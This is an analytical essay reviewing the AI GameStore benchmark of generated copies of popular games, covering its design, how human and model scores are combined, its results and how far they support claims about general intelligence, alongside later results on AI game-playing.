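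Every game uses only the keyboard, keeps score, can be paused, and has several levels of increasing difficulty. To check that the copies resembled the originals, Ying and colleagues had 25 people play the ten public games and then watch clips of the original and of an unrelated game. The participants rated the similarity of the rules and actions at 85.6 out of 100 for the original and 16.8 for the unrelated game. The copies are clearly recognisable, but comparing them with an unrelated game is a weak test of how closely they match the originals.

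The filters removed much of what makes some popular games demanding, such as building a city over several weeks or learning to trust a teammate, neither of which is possible in two minutes. Ying and colleagues compared descriptions of their games with those of about 345,000 commercial titles. They found close matches in 29 of the 31 largest families of games, but too few story games, simulations, real-time strategy games and quizzes. They describe their current collection as a small slice of some of the simplest games. The argument about all human games therefore gives little reason to treat a score on these hundred as a measure of general intelligence.

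### Ninety private games

Ying and colleagues published 10 games and kept the other 90 private so that developers could not train on them. A model may have learned from text about Angry Birds that the birds fly in an arc, but not how the levels in the copy are laid out.

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), an earlier benchmark, also tests models on machine-made games, but these aren't based on games that people play. In each game, the model plays against a reinforcement learning agent, and most of its losses are outright defeats by that agent. In one game, OpenAI's o1 captured a piece but left its own side undefended, and the opponent advanced to win. Such results depend on the opponent's strength, so it is hard to say how well a person would have done. AI GameStore scores every model relative to people who played the same game.

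Keeping the games private gives only limited protection. Ying and colleagues tested the models through the companies' online services, so descriptions and screenshots of the private games passed through the companies' computers. They also offer access to the full set on request. The copies resemble the originals, so a model could benefit from general knowledge of a game such as Water Sort, in which the player pours coloured liquids between tubes. Ying and colleagues accept that no benchmark can rule out all such help. Their best defence is probably that they can replace a leaked game with half an hour's work.

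### Two minutes of play

Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people online. Each played ten of the games for two minutes each, so about 11 people played each game. Seven models played every game three times: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 32B. The game paused every second while a model chose its next key presses, so the models took roughly 12 to 18 times as long as people did.

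GPT-5.2 came first with a score of 8.5, but the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. Each model scored less than 1 per cent of the human median on 30 to 40 per cent of the games, and between 10 and 30 per cent of the median on most of the others. The models beat the median person on a handful of games, mostly easy ones in which a simple strategy works if the player carries it out fast enough.

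In the copy of Water Sort, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour liquid onto a different colour, which is against the rules. People make this mistake too, but they soon stop. In the copy of Angry Birds, the model often fired horizontally, ignoring gravity, or fired away from the target. Ying and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of physics. That is a reasonable explanation for the horizontal shots, but the model may have fired away from the target because it misread the picture or the controls.

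The current version of the paper adds a result for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 12.46 on the ten public games when run inside Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Opus 4.5 scored 5.91 in the ordinary harness. Ying and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness, but the model changed as well. Ten games are also too few for a precise comparison, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.06 to 16.90, which includes the newer score.

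Scores like these go out of date quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent in March 2026 to more than 60 per cent by September, even without a special harness. The AI GameStore results reflect what models could do in late 2025, so they are a poor guide to current abilities.

### How the average treats failures

To combine a hundred games with different scoring systems, Ying and colleagues first express each result as a percentage of the human median:

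s = 100 × model's points / median human points

They raise any value below 1 to 1 and lower any value above 10,000 to 10,000. They then take the geometric mean, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root:

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

With an arithmetic mean, one extreme result could outweigh all the others. A model that scored 10,000 on one game and 1 on each of the other 99 would have an arithmetic mean of about 101, slightly better than the human median, but a geometric mean of about 1.1.

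The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because it depends heavily on the games where a model makes little or no progress. Suppose a model scores 1 on 35 per cent of the games and 30 on the rest, which is roughly the pattern in the experiment. Its geometric mean is 1^0.35 × 30^0.65, or about 9, while its arithmetic mean is about 20. If the minimum score were 0.1 instead of 1, the geometric mean would fall to about 4, even though the model had played the same way.

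The choice of average also affects how much each improvement counts. If the imaginary model doubled its score from 30 to 60 on the games it could already play, its geometric mean would rise from 9 to 14. If it instead went from 1 to 5 on the games it had failed, its geometric mean would rise to 16, although it would still play those games very badly. An improvement from nothing to half a per cent of the human level would not change the mean. Readers of the headline figure therefore also need to know how many games were at the minimum and what the model scored on the others.

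The human figure of 100 combines the median results from separate games, so an individual may not reach it overall. Someone who scored 200 on half the games and 25 on the other half would have a geometric mean of about 71. A fairer comparison would calculate this mean for each person over the ten games they played.

### Was the problem reaction speed?

About 45 of the hundred games need quick reactions, and a model that has to plan a second of key presses in advance can't respond to anything that happens during that second. To find out how much this mattered, Ying and colleagues recalculated the scores using only games that demand little timing or coordination, most of them puzzles and turn-based games. The models' geometric means changed little, ranging from 5.9 to 8.2.

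Slow reactions therefore don't explain most of the gap, but other features of the harness might. Even in a slow puzzle, the model could send several moves before it saw the result of the first. It also had to read the board from screenshots, and GPT-5.2 sometimes mistook a half-full tube for an empty one. A sensible plan based on that mistake would still fail. A tester could separate these problems by stopping the game after every key press, or by describing the board in words.

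In other respects, the pause helped the models. A person had to think and move within 120 seconds, but a model's thinking time did not count.

### What the ability ratings can show

Three of the researchers rated how much each game demanded of seven abilities, from 0 (none) to 5 (an extremely sophisticated level). One of these abilities was world-model learning, which means working out hidden rules through play. The raters worked independently before discussing their differences. Their agreement was 0.81 overall, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.56 for the ability they rated least consistently.

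The next table sorts 98 of the games by the ability with the highest rating and gives the models' geometric mean on each group.

| Main demand | Games | Models' score (human median = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Timing and coordination | 38 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| No single main demand | 29 | 4.7 |
| World-model learning | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
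| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |
| Memory | 0 | – |

Several of these groups are far too small to support a conclusion. The social reasoning score, for example, comes from only one game, and most computer-controlled characters in the collection don't adapt to the player.

The main analysis uses larger groups. It counts a game under every ability for which its rating reaches a given level, so one game can appear in several groups. Ying and colleagues conclude that memory, planning and world-model learning were the models' greatest weaknesses. But no game has memory as its single main demand, so a game that requires a lot of memory is usually difficult in some other way too. The models also did worse on games that demanded more abilities, so their low scores on memory games may be partly due to the games' other demands.

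Suppose a model has perfect memory but plans badly, so it scores 30 on games that need little planning and 3 on games that need a lot. If eight of the ten games in the memory group also need a lot of planning, the model's geometric mean for the group is about 4.8. A reader could easily mistake this low score for a sign of poor memory.

Ying and colleagues had too few games to estimate the effect of each ability separately, and they suggest using measurement layouts once the collection is larger. Their tools for making variants offer a more direct method. If a game shows only part of a map, a researcher could ask for a version that shows the whole map but is otherwise the same. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions would be reasonable evidence about its memory.

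The models' ranking on each of six abilities resembles their ranking on an established test of something similar, with correlations from 0.66 for world-model learning to 0.90 for physical reasoning. But these correlations may reflect general quality, since a model that is better at most things will rank high on all these tests. The overall AI GameStore ranking also has a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of model quality. If the planning score measures planning in particular, it should match planning tests more closely than it matches tests of vision or memory, but seven models are too few to show that reliably.

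### Do new games still defeat AI?

In the NYU paper, Togelius and his co-authors make a much stronger claim than Ying and colleagues do. They write that a language model faces "almost certain failure" at a game it has not seen before. They propose testing whether an AI system can learn to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store in the time a person would need, without having trained on those games. Togelius had already described general video game playing as the ideal testbed for general AI in 2016.

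NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises why AI systems struggle with unfamiliar games. Agents trained by reinforcement learning become expert at one exact game but may fail when its colours change. Planning programs like those for chess need a fast and accurate simulation, which most video games don't provide. Language models have learned mostly from text and have little experience of acting in games. When they finish a well-known game, they often rely on software built for it.

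There was good evidence for this view when the paper appeared. The AI GameStore results fit it, and so does *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which gave language models a text version of the games from the General Video Game AI competition. GPT-4o mini failed most levels across 118 games, including small ones that people would find simple, though it was a small model even in 2024. After updating the competition's games for language models, Togelius said of the models in an interview for NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

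Later results contradict the claim that failure is almost certain. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than the median human tester in ARC-AGI-3's private games, which come with no instructions. Those games don't advance until the player moves, and they use a coarse grid, so the results don't show how well the model would do in a fast game with detailed graphics.

Newer models have also begun to learn from repeated play, which language models lack the mechanisms to do, according to the NYU summary. The research group Epoch AI tests models on the board game Earthborne Rangers and scores them by how many of 21 objectives they achieve. Early models learned little from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially over ten games. The models may have read about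 the game, since it is published, but earlier reading would explain improvement between attempts less well than it would explain a high first score.

Successes in famous games are less relevant to the claim. Benchmark.pl's *GPT 6 nauczyło się grać w Portala* (2026) reports that GPT-6 finished Portal, a puzzle game set in three-dimensional rooms, by watching the screen and without human help. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, found that models win more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest, though they could barely win at all months earlier. Both games have been on sale for years, and there is plenty of advice about them online. The results do show that current models can control a complicated game for a long time, which many earlier models could not.

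Novelty probably doesn't fully explain why models do badly at games. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested language models on Zork, a text adventure from 1977 with published maps and solutions, and found that they completed only about 10 per cent of it. The player has to remember how the rooms connect and what the character is carrying. Because Zork is old and entirely text, the models must have had trouble with something other than unfamiliar rules or pictures, such as keeping track of a long game.

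Language models can also make up for lacking a simulation by writing one. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave a language model the written rules of a game and some records of play, and had it turn them into a program. A standard planning method then used the program to look ahead. The system did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of ten board and card games, four of which the researchers had invented for the test. The NYU researchers regard programming as one "game" that AI has mastered, and here it helped with other games. But the system was given the rules, while the player of a new video game has to discover many of them.

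The hundred-game challenge is harder than any of these tests. It includes long games, fast games and games with other players, and it limits practice to what a person would need. Popular Science cites research in which a curiosity-driven reinforcement learning agent took about four million key presses, or 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even completely new rules in under ten hours. Success on ARC-AGI-3 makes it less plausible that current models would fail at every unfamiliar game, but it does not show that they could learn most commercial games as quickly as people do.
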